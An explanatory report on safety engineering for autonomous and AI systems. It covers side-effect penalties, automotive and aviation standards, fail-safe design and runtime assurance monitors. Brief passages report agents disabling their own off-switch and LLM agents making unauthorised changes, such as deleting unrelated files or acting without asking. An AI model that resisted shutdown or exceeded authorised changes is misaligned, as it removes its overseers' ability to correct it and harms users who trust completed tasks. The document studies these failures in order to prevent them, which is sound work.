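R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total future reward the system could earn if it took the given action and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, a robot might earn 1 point by a short route that breaks a vase, or 0.9 by a longer route that disturbs nothing. It has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces one of them to 4. The total change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. If the penalty weight λ is 0.67, the short route scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.8, which is less than 0.9, so the robot takes the longer route. If λ is 0.2, the short route scores 0.94, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

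Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An agent without the penalty caused the side effect in three of them. It pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. With the full method, the agent avoided the side effects in all five worlds. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which supports the idea that many goals depend on the same things.

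An agent using a simpler version of the method, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled its off-switch because the penalty for doing so was too small. For example, if a single auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 times the one before, staying on forever is worth 250 points. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so it can still expect 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1 point, although an agent that kept doing nothing would be shut down and lose nearly all 250. The full method corrected this by simulating several steps of inaction.

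Other problems are harder to correct. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car on a motorway. A penalty may also fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. In their example, a chemical plant's control system loses points for the weight of the plant's waste, so it may release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Auxiliary goals can reflect such differences, but the designer then has to specify what matters again.

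A penalty for side effects can also fail because of what it compares the present with. Suppose an agent earns points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can reduce the penalty by collecting the points and putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But according to Lindner and colleagues, this also removes the incentive for useful tidying up. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalised immediately because the wind might knock over a vase, and it gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

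The strength of the penalty, λ, is also difficult to set. A designer can start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it gradually. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the next reduction skips it and makes the agent unsafe.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. Compared with an agent without the penalty, it reduced side effects by about 72 per cent in the best of four tasks, but by only about a quarter in another. A cruder penalty on any change to the grid sometimes prevented more side effects, but it usually kept the agent from earning any reward in the task where new cells appeared at random. At high values of λ, the agent with the main penalty stopped moving.

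### Side effects in 2025 and 2026

Impact penalties are not a standard safeguard for real machines. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that these penalties suit only fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require information about the environment's state that an agent in an open setting lacks.

Researchers are still developing new versions of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes one that counts only changes for the worse, which lets an agent improve things freely. But when Turner and colleagues counted only losses in 2019, the agent again disabled its off-switch, because staying on made its auxiliary goals easier to achieve, and the new version may have the same problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman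 and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting the penalty's strength during use.

Most research on side effects in language-model agents has measured them rather than trained agents to avoid them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also causes damage, for example by deleting unrelated files. The user sees that the task is done and may not look any further.

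*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures something similar in office work. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they recorded the goal and the changes the user had authorised. A model might have to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, for instance, without cancelling the rest. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs. They also did so in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal, and a test that checked only the goal would have passed these runs.

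Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. If a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to be forwarded and there were two such emails, the model had instructions to ask which one. But the models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with unauthorised changes fell to 4.1 per cent. Across all tasks, this share ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, so these rates may be out of date.

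In a smaller experiment with three of the models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. The figures count unauthorised changes whether or not they caused harm, and some, such as a comment on a ticket, may cause none. They also depend on the researchers' view of what each user had authorised. When three other people reviewed 13 of the tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous, they agreed that the model needed to ask in only ten.

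## Safety standards for harm without a fault

If nobody can write a complete specification for an autonomous system, the system can meet its specification and still hurt someone. Older safety standards mostly address faults that make a product depart from its design. Newer ones also cover vehicles that cause harm while every part works as built.

### What ISO 26262 leaves out

The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, covers faults in a road vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously, such as braking for no reason. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could happen, and how easily someone could keep control. The ratings determine how strict the protective measures must be. This method is harder to apply to a driverless van, because the third rating usually depends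 on a driver.

A bigger difficulty is how ISO 26262 defines a hazard. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that the standard's hazards come from "malfunctioning behavior", which means a failure or a departure from the design intent. The standard therefore assumes that a vehicle is safe if it works as designed. This is reasonable for an electric steering motor, because engineers can fully describe what it should do. It is less reasonable for a van that has to judge from camera images whether a shape is a child, because the van may get it wrong even when the camera and software both work as designed.

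ISO (2022) addresses this gap in ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. The standard began as a provisional document in 2019, and the 2022 edition extended it to every level of driving automation. It works alongside ISO 26262 and several other standards, each of which covers different causes of harm:

| Cause of harm | Example | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in electronics or software | The camera loses its picture | ISO 26262 |
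| A limit of the design | The camera works but mistakes a shadow for a child | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver falls asleep while supervising the car | ISO 21448 |
| An attack | A hacker sends false commands to the brakes | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The technology itself | A laser scanner damages someone's eye | IEC 60825 |

ISO 21448 does not cover established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

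### Insufficiencies and triggers

ISO 21448 calls the limits of a design *functional insufficiencies* and divides them into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers wrote down. For example, if the designers of a self-driving car leave out an unusual road sign, the car cannot respond to it properly. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as when a camera cannot see far enough or a computer is too slow.

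An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Engineers can improve recognition or keep the system out of situations where the trigger occurs.

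People can trigger accidents too. A driver might switch on a motorway system in a town, where it does not react to stop signs. Misuse can also make an accident worse without triggering it. A driver who falls asleep does not make the car steer badly, but cannot correct it. Such an accident may require two insufficiencies, one in the steering system and one in the camera that should have detected that the driver was asleep. ISO includes reasonably foreseeable misuse of this kind, but excludes deliberate abuse.

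### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A driverless van might meet all of these:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person steps onto a crossing and the van stops | The van brakes for a person reflected in a shiny tanker |
| **Unknown** | A parade of people in dinosaur costumes, which the van would handle well | A mirrored shop window that nobody has tested, which would also make the van brake |

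Engineers reduce the known hazardous area first. They change the design or restrict where the van may go, then test whether each scenario is still hazardous. The unknown hazardous area is harder to reduce because engineers have to find a scenario before they can fix it. They look for these scenarios by analysing the design, driving in ordinary traffic and running simulations. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous area, so that area may grow for a while even though the van has not become more dangerous.

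Narrowing the operational design domain can reduce both hazardous areas. If the van stays off streets with mirrored windows, developers don't yet have to solve the problem those windows cause, but the van must recognise such streets or follow a route that avoids them.

### A reflection in a tanker

The tanker example illustrates the process. The van follows a polished steel tanker past a bus stop, and the back of the tanker reflects a woman waiting on the pavement. The van's image classifier labels the reflection as a person in the road, so the van brakes hard and a car hits it from behind. The numbers below are invented.

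The team first describes the function: the van brakes for any person in its lane when driving on city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour. It then identifies unnecessary hard braking as a hazard and decides how much of that risk to accept. It might, for example, use traffic statistics to set the limit at one rear-end collision from this cause per 10 million kilometres.

Next, the team looks for causes. The classifier cannot tell a reflected person from a real one, which is a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition is a shiny surface ahead with someone nearby. There is also an insufficiency of specification, because nobody wrote down what the van should do when its camera detects a person and its radar does not.

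In early trials, the van brakes hard for a reflection once per 100,000 kilometres. If one in 50 of these events leads to a collision, there will be one collision per 5 million kilometres. That is twice the rate the team accepts, so the team has to change something.

ISO lists several kinds of change. The team could modify the system so that it brakes hard only if the radar also detects an object. The team could also restrict the van to routes that tankers rarely use. In some vehicles the system could hand control to a driver, but this van has no driver.

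The radar check could create a new hazard. A person standing beside a large metal vehicle may return only a faint echo, so the van might not brake for them. The team decides that the van should brake gently when only the camera detects a person and hard when both sensors do. The team then has to assess the risk that gentle braking won't stop the van in time to avoid hitting a real pedestrian, which could be much worse than a dented bumper.

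The team tests the sensors, the planning software and the brakes separately, then the whole van, with tankers of different shapes and the sun at different angles. Suppose hard braking for reflections falls to once per 400,000 kilometres. That means one collision per 20 million kilometres, which is within the limit. Later, in ordinary driving, the van brakes for a reflection in a mirrored shop window. The team adds this scenario to its list and repeats the steps.

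The 2022 edition added a chapter on operation, under which a manufacturer keeps watching for new problems in its vehicles after release. For example, if a mirrored office block goes up the following year, the first sign of trouble might be several vans braking at the same corner.

### How much risk may remain

The limit of one collision per 10 million kilometres is an *acceptance criterion*. ISO allows other kinds, including the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. An engineer can also compare a hazard with something that drivers already manage. For example, if a lane-keeping system sometimes nudges a car sideways by mistake, a nudge no stronger than a gust of wind might be acceptable.

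A *validation target* is a test result that would support the claim that the van meets the criterion. If one in 50 false alarms causes a collision, the criterion allows an average of one false alarm per 200,000 kilometres, or five per million kilometres. The target for a million-kilometre test should be lower than five, because a van with a slightly higher average could still record only five by chance.

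Manufacturers must choose their own criterion for deciding whether few enough unknown triggers remain. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) criticises ISO 21448 for giving no guidance on how to set this criterion numerically. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and release vans with very different levels of risk. A single number might not suit both a delivery van in a quiet suburb and a taxi outside a school, but without any numbers a regulator has little basis for comparing the vehicles.

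Koopman and Widen object to the standard's assumption that engineers can find and fix enough hazards before release. That assumption may fail if hazards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that much of the risk comes from many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose a van faces 10,000 hazards, each turning up once in a billion kilometres. The van will meet one of them every 100,000 kilometres on average, but fixing a hundred of them would remove only 1 per cent of the risk.

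Two more recent ISO documents cover AI and automated driving in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including their training data. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. Both are specifications that ISO issues while a subject is still developing, not full international standards. ISO 21448 was first issued in this way in 2019.

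### UL 4600 and the safety case

The American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard requires the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle to write an assurance case about safety, usually called a *safety case*, rather than setting a list of tests for the vehicle to pass.

For the van, one claim might be that it rarely brakes for reflections. The evidence would include test drives and simulations, and the manufacturer would have to explain why they represent the streets where the van will work. An assessor could object that all the test drives were in cloudy weather. A fixed test with a shiny tanker would be easier to run, and its results would be easier to compare between companies, but a manufacturer could tune its van to pass that test without learning whether it brakes for reflections in shop windows.

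Koopman and Widen describe several ways UL 4600 differs from the ISO standards. It counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, as well as injuries to people. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. The motor industry tends to check each hazard separately, which can hide a high total risk. If a van has 200 hazards, each expected to kill one person per 10 billion kilometres, every one may look acceptable, but together they would be expected to kill one person per 50 million kilometres.

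UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the safety argument still holds after release. If the safety case for the van depends on no more than one false alarm per 200,000 kilometres and the fleet's actual rate is one per 80,000, the manufacturer knows which claim has failed. This monitoring deals with rare hazards better than a single decision before release.

The manufacturer has a lot of freedom, however, because its own safety case defines what "safe" means. UL 4600 limits this freedom with long lists of subjects that the case should consider, but a weak definition could still produce a tidy argument for a dangerous vehicle. Much depends on whether the assessor is willing and able to reject it. (Koopman was the main technical author of UL 4600, so his account is well informed but not independent.)

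### SACE and complex environments

The University of York publishes more detailed instructions for building such an argument. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into two claims, one about operation inside the intended conditions and one about operation outside them. Eight stages then provide the evidence:

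1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Decide how the system should operate to stay safe in them.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Check that the design can meet the requirements.
6. Look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the system.

A problem found at a later stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

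The first stage depends heavily on how detailed the description is. If the description of an office mentions "walls" but not what they are made of, the team may forget that a laser scanner can miss a glass wall. Likewise, the description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children, because they behave differently. But if the team lists every possible detail, there will be too many combinations to analyse.

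In the second stage, the team describes each hazard as a situation combined with a decision. "The van follows a shiny tanker past a bus stop in low sun, and decides to brake hard" is much easier to investigate than "unnecessary braking". This format also covers decisions that are dangerous even when all the equipment works.

SACE also requires arguments about confidence. A team that lists 300 hazardous scenarios and shows that the van handles each one must also explain why it believes the list is nearly complete, for example by comparing it with records of what similar vans have encountered. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so they also want systems that can cope with situations their designers did not anticipate.

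In the seventh stage, the team must show that the van can detect when it has left its intended conditions, for example because a shower has become a flood. The team must also show that the van can leave and re-enter those conditions safely, and reduce risk while outside them. Stopping may be part of the answer, but it would be dangerous in a flooded underpass.

SACE does not cover some important questions. It starts from an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", and it covers work before deployment but not the management of safety afterwards. It also concentrates on one system at a time. A team could use it to consider what happens when a hospital robot meets another robot, but it does not address the extra problems of robots that work together. The team would also need something like AERoS for those.

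The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, takes a looser approach. It sets objectives for autonomous systems, such as tolerating inputs unlike those in training, and lets engineers choose how to meet them (SCSC, 2022). In 2022 it acknowledged that the objectives were not yet "proven through use". There is little direct evidence that following safety standards of any kind prevents accidents, partly because most of their requirements cover documents and procedures and relate to harm only indirectly.

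### Code that nobody asked for

Aviation has a stricter rule about unintended functions. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement is a defect, even if it has never caused trouble.

Testing helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for. They write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the program run. If the tests for a landing-gear controller never run one block of 40 lines, the tests may be incomplete, someone may have forgotten to write down a requirement, or the block may be left over from an older aircraft. Engineers normally remove leftover code. They may keep code for an optional feature that a particular aircraft does not use, but they have to show that it cannot run by accident.

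This is a good way to find forgotten code, but it is less useful against emergent behaviour. The two hospital robots that block a corridor contain no unnecessary code. Each correctly carries out a stop rule that somebody asked for.

A working group that grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to express the purpose of such rules more generally. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties it proposed as a sufficient basis for approving a product:

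- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has "no unacceptable impact".

Innocuity is more permissive than a ban on everything unnecessary. A company that needs only six of a component's ten functions can reuse the component and keep the other four if it shows that they do not undermine safety. Innocuity also gives extra protection against side effects of design decisions made later in development.

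The corridor robots would pass the tests for correctness and innocuity but fail on intent, because the hospital wanted beds to get through and nobody wrote that down. Innocuity applies only to parts that aren't required, so it does not cover harmful behaviour that arises from required ones. A company that wants to limit emergent behaviour therefore has to focus most on intent, which is also the hardest of the three properties to prove. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three to be sufficient.

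In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway compare the properties with car safety standards. They match innocuity with ISO 21448, because both deal with unintended behaviour in a product that works correctly. The match is only partial, because an insufficiency of specification, such as a missing road sign, is a failure of intent rather than innocuity.

### Why trained networks resist tracing

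A neural network does not have separate lines of code for each thing it does. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned aviation standard, describes the design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs". Engineers can trace the program that runs the network to its requirements, but they cannot match particular weights to a requirement such as detecting a runway.

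Measuring which code the tests run also tells engineers almost nothing about unintended behaviour in a typical neural network. An ordinary program does not run its landing instructions while the aircraft is cruising, but a typical network puts every image through the same calculations, whether it shows a runway or a cow. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage.

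Aviation's answer is to control the data and the training as carefully as engineers control ordinary code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *learning assurance*. Its guidance replaces or supplements the usual checks roughly as follows:

| For ordinary code | For a trained network |
|---|---|
| State what each function must do | Also state how accurate the network must be and what its data must cover |
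| Trace code to requirements | Trace each version of the network to its data and training run |
| Check which code the tests run | Test on separate data and estimate how well the network will handle new inputs |
| Check the program on the aircraft's computer | Also check that the network behaves there as it did after training |

Suppose a network that recognises runways fails on snowy mornings. Tracing could reveal that only 12 of its 50,000 training images showed snow. This helps engineers correct that fault, but it does not show that the network has no others. A requirement to include snowy images also depends on somebody thinking of snow.

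Regulators therefore limit where designers may use trained networks. Aviation standards grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B, C and D as the consequences become less serious. EASA initially excludes networks from components at levels A and B, and accepts only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The FAA's first approvals will also be for networks that do not change in operation. This prevents a network from developing new unwanted behaviour in flight, but it can still have unwanted behaviour from its training.

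The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show the safety of a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D because a pilot decides whether to take its advice. This was a sensible first case, but the FAA can learn little from it about how to approve a network that lands an aircraft by itself.

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that emphasises the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA's position is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. Evidence about the finished network has limits too, because nobody can test every image it might receive.

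The standard is also late. In August 2025 its drafters planned to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover levels C and D at most.

EASA has moved further towards general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released further draft guidance, which EASA (2026) says will extend to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations without a human user present. Yet in a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still acknowledged that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully in requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine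 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, also calls for new standards and certification processes for AI.

Sometimes engineers can show that a network is harmless without showing that it is right. Daw and Holloway describe a network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its developers established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that their data were representative enough. This would not be enough for approval under the three properties, and innocuity would be much harder to establish for a network that steers.

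### Gaps that no single standard closes

Burton and McDermid argue that complexity is the common cause of the remaining gaps. They start with the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is in its specification. This gap grows when the surroundings are unpredictable, the system is complicated, or a machine takes over decisions from people who understand the context.

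Because of this gap, engineers may not know what safe behaviour would be in every situation, how the system's sensors and software will perform, or how far to trust the evidence in their own safety case. In the tanker example, the team might be unsure whether the van should brake for an unclear shape, whether the radar will detect it, and whether a million kilometres of driving included enough tankers.

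Standards can reduce each kind of uncertainty, but Burton and McDermid think current standards depend too much on what engineers already know. ISO 26262 protects a vehicle against modelled faults. ISO 21448 covers known triggering conditions and requires an argument that unknown ones are rare enough. That argument becomes less certain as a system becomes more complex, and triggers that combine several states of the vehicle and its surroundings may be impossible to predict.

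They therefore distinguish *robustness*, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from *resilience*, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. A van that recognises reflections in tankers is robust against them. A van that slows down whenever its sensors disagree has some resilience, because it may cope with reflections that nobody has imagined. Fail-safe mechanisms can provide some resilience, but it is hard to verify because testers can only try events that somebody has thought of.

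Burton and McDermid also want companies and regulators to take part. Suppose one company supplies the van's camera, another writes the software and a third runs the fleet. The camera supplier may know about problems with reflections, while the fleet operator has the records of sudden braking. Neither would discover the whole problem without the other's information, and no technical standard for the camera would make them share it. A regulator could require the sharing and restrict the vans if the reported problems got worse.

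Burton and McDermid define complexity by strict emergence, meaning behaviour that nobody could predict even from full knowledge of a system's parts. The case for resilience does not need so strong a definition, because there are too many predictable problems for engineers to consider and they will miss some.

### Redefining safety

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, draw on incidents with driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems to argue that the definition of safety needs to change. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Some of the cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash but could delay a fire engine. Nobody definitively linked these incidents to an injury, but a safety standard based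 mainly on crashes could miss this danger entirely.

In another incident, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is normally safe after a collision, but not with someone under the car.

Koopman and Widen identify four duties that human drivers used to perform and that present definitions do not fully cover:

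- dealing with a world that nobody can describe completely;
- recognising when conditions have gone beyond what the vehicle can handle;
- fitting in with other road users, including emergency crews;
- obeying legal and ethical limits.

The last of these can conflict with reducing harm overall. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 15 of them pedestrians. Driverless cars cut the total to 50, but pedestrian deaths double to 30. Judged by total risk, the cars are an improvement, but many pedestrians would object to being put in more danger so that other people are safer.

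Koopman and Widen would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*. One constraint would usually limit the total risk. Others might forbid shifting risk onto a vulnerable group or breaking traffic laws. They mention a driver-assistance system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, the system would still break the law by design.

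Their definition of a *loss* would include harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine, and their definition of *risk* would include patterns of losses. This matters because 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Each incident might be minor, but together they could show that one community bears too much of the risk. (Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, which probably explains some of the concentration.)

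They would also remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A manufacturer could then no longer defend a van as safe in the conditions it was designed for if the van could not recognise that those conditions had ended.

Constraining a system's behaviour can be more practical than predicting every consequence. Designers may be unable to calculate how a stopped driverless taxi will affect the response to a fire three streets away, but they can require the taxi to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. They can also program other taxis to avoid a street where one is already stuck.

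Treating safety as a set of constraints makes it harder to decide when a vehicle is safe enough. With a single measure of safety, a company can accept a little more of one risk in exchange for much less of another. Constraints require someone to decide which ones are absolute, and residents, passengers and fire crews may disagree. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion and do not provide a procedure for settling such disputes. They do require engineers to keep collecting evidence throughout a vehicle's life, so that a constraint nobody thought of before release can be added to the safety case.

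## Fail-safe design and runtime limits

Limits on what a system can do, such as a small robot's low weight and speed, cover even behaviour that nobody anticipated, whereas engineers can add a constraint to a safety case only after somebody has thought of it. For example, a robot lawnmower that cuts power to its blades whenever it tips over is safer whether a software error or a child tipped it.

The tilt switch is a *fail-safe mechanism*, a part of a design that brings the system to an acceptably safe state when something goes wrong. The mower has an obvious safe state, with its blades stopped, but other machines are harder to make safe.

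### IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE's project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), states that developers and operators need clear technical criteria for ending an operation safely, because a system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm its users, society and the environment. The working group expected to submit the standard for final approval in October 2019, but IEEE did not publish it until July 2024.

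IEEE (2024) describes the result as a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Designers should build these mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". For the lawnmower, this might mean that the tilt switch works in the rain, that an investigator can find out why the blades stopped, and that a named person is responsible for the design. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, the working group's chair, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework". Cutting the power makes a lawnmower safe but causes a drone to fall, so a standard this broad could hardly prescribe one mechanism for every machine.

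IEEE's index terms for the standard include "anomalous behavior" as well as failure. In the ordinary sense, anomalous behaviour is behaviour that people don't expect, and it can occur without a broken part, as when the two hospital robots block a corridor. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper on the draft, attributes failures to worn components and a harsh environment, but also to a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. A van that brakes for a person reflected in a tanker has an inadequate model, so a mechanism that reacts only to broken parts would not help it.

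In 2017 the project behind IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* aimed to provide procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, with instructions for improving systems that performed poorly. The scope of the published standard omits this aim. The online catalogue StandICT still has the old description, so a buyer who relies on it may expect the standard to provide a grade. A grade would make products easier to compare, but it would have to combine different qualities. For example, it is not obvious which of two drones fails more safely if one lands itself in 99 per cent of emergencies, sometimes on a road, and the other does so in only 95 per cent, but always in an empty field.

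The working group also published the research it had collected. Version 2.1 of this evidence base lists 505 sources, including 365 systematic reviews, 70 empirical studies and 44 standards. Wallace warns that a source's inclusion does not mean it influenced the standard. Some sources were also gathered for a later extension. The list makes it easier to check what the group had available, but it is not evidence that machines designed to IEEE 7009 cause less harm.

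That extension is P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which IEEE approved as a project in November 2024. It covers interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously. These would form part of a safety management system, the routine by which an organisation monitors and controls risk. In a hospital, for example, control-room software might detect that a robot has not moved for ten minutes and alert someone who can restart it. The project's status is unclear. Its own IEEE page lists it as active and unfinished, but the page for IEEE 7009 lists no active projects for the same working group.

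### Runtime assurance

Some control software is too complicated for engineers to verify, especially if it includes a neural network. *Runtime assurance* lets them use it anyway, with a simpler system watching over it. A warehouse robot with a learned route planner might have these parts:

1. **A complex controller.** The learned planner chooses the robot's speed and direction. It works well in tests, but nobody can prove that it always will.
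2. **A trusted monitor.** A short program reads the robot's speed and its distance from whatever is ahead, many times a second. It is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.
3. **A switching condition.** This is the rule by which the monitor decides that the planner may no longer drive. It has to apply while there is still time to prevent a collision.
4. **A backup controller.** When the condition applies, the monitor disconnects the planner and the backup takes over. In this robot, all the backup does is brake.

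Engineers then do not have to prove the planner safe and can concentrate on the other three parts. They can also replace the planner without repeating the whole safety argument, provided the new version cannot bypass the monitor or make the robot exceed the speeds and accelerations they assumed.

The Department of Defense guidebook includes runtime assurance among its test methods. A monitor can protect people and equipment while testers try out an unproven controller. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers using non-AI safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls.

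A monitor that only reports problems performs *runtime verification*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse where software checked whether a robot on an overhead gantry kept far enough from a human operator. In *runtime assurance*, the system also acts on what the monitor finds.

### When the robot has to brake

The switching condition for the warehouse robot depends on its stopping distance. If the robot travels at speed v and its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. It also keeps moving at full speed during the reaction delay t, before the brakes take effect:

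stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. It covers 0.6 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the obstacle is still at least 1.6 metres away.

The delay has to include the time between checks. If the monitor checked only every half second and the designers forgot to count this, it could measure a safe distance of 1.7 metres at one check and 0.7 metres at the next, when it would be too late to stop.

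Other changes in the situation also change the distance:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary pallet, dry floor | 1.6 m |
| The planner is speeding up by 1 m/s² during the delay | About 2.0 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 2.6 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 3.55 m |
| The robot travels twice as fast, dry floor | 5.2 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The person adds nearly 2 metres because they keep walking for the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop.

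If the designers set the condition correctly, the robot will not drive into a stationary obstacle, whatever the planner does. At each check, either the robot has enough room to continue until the next check and still stop, or the backup starts to brake, so the proof does not require knowledge of how the planner works.

The monitor can prevent a collision only if the robot starts with enough room to stop, the sensor detects the obstacle and measures its distance correctly, and the brakes and the delay before braking are no worse than the designers assumed. If they assumed a dry floor and somebody has spilled water, the robot will begin braking 1.6 metres from a pallet and hit it at about 1.4 metres per second, 70 per cent of its original speed. The monitor and brakes must also keep working when the planner fails, so a power fault that disables all three would defeat the design.

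An obstacle can also appear too close for the robot to stop in time. This would happen if someone stepped out from behind a shelf one metre away while the robot was moving at 2 metres per second. The designers could limit the robot to 1.4 metres per second beside shelves, which would let it stop in about 0.9 metres. Even then, a person could walk into the stopped robot, because the monitor controls only the robot's movement.

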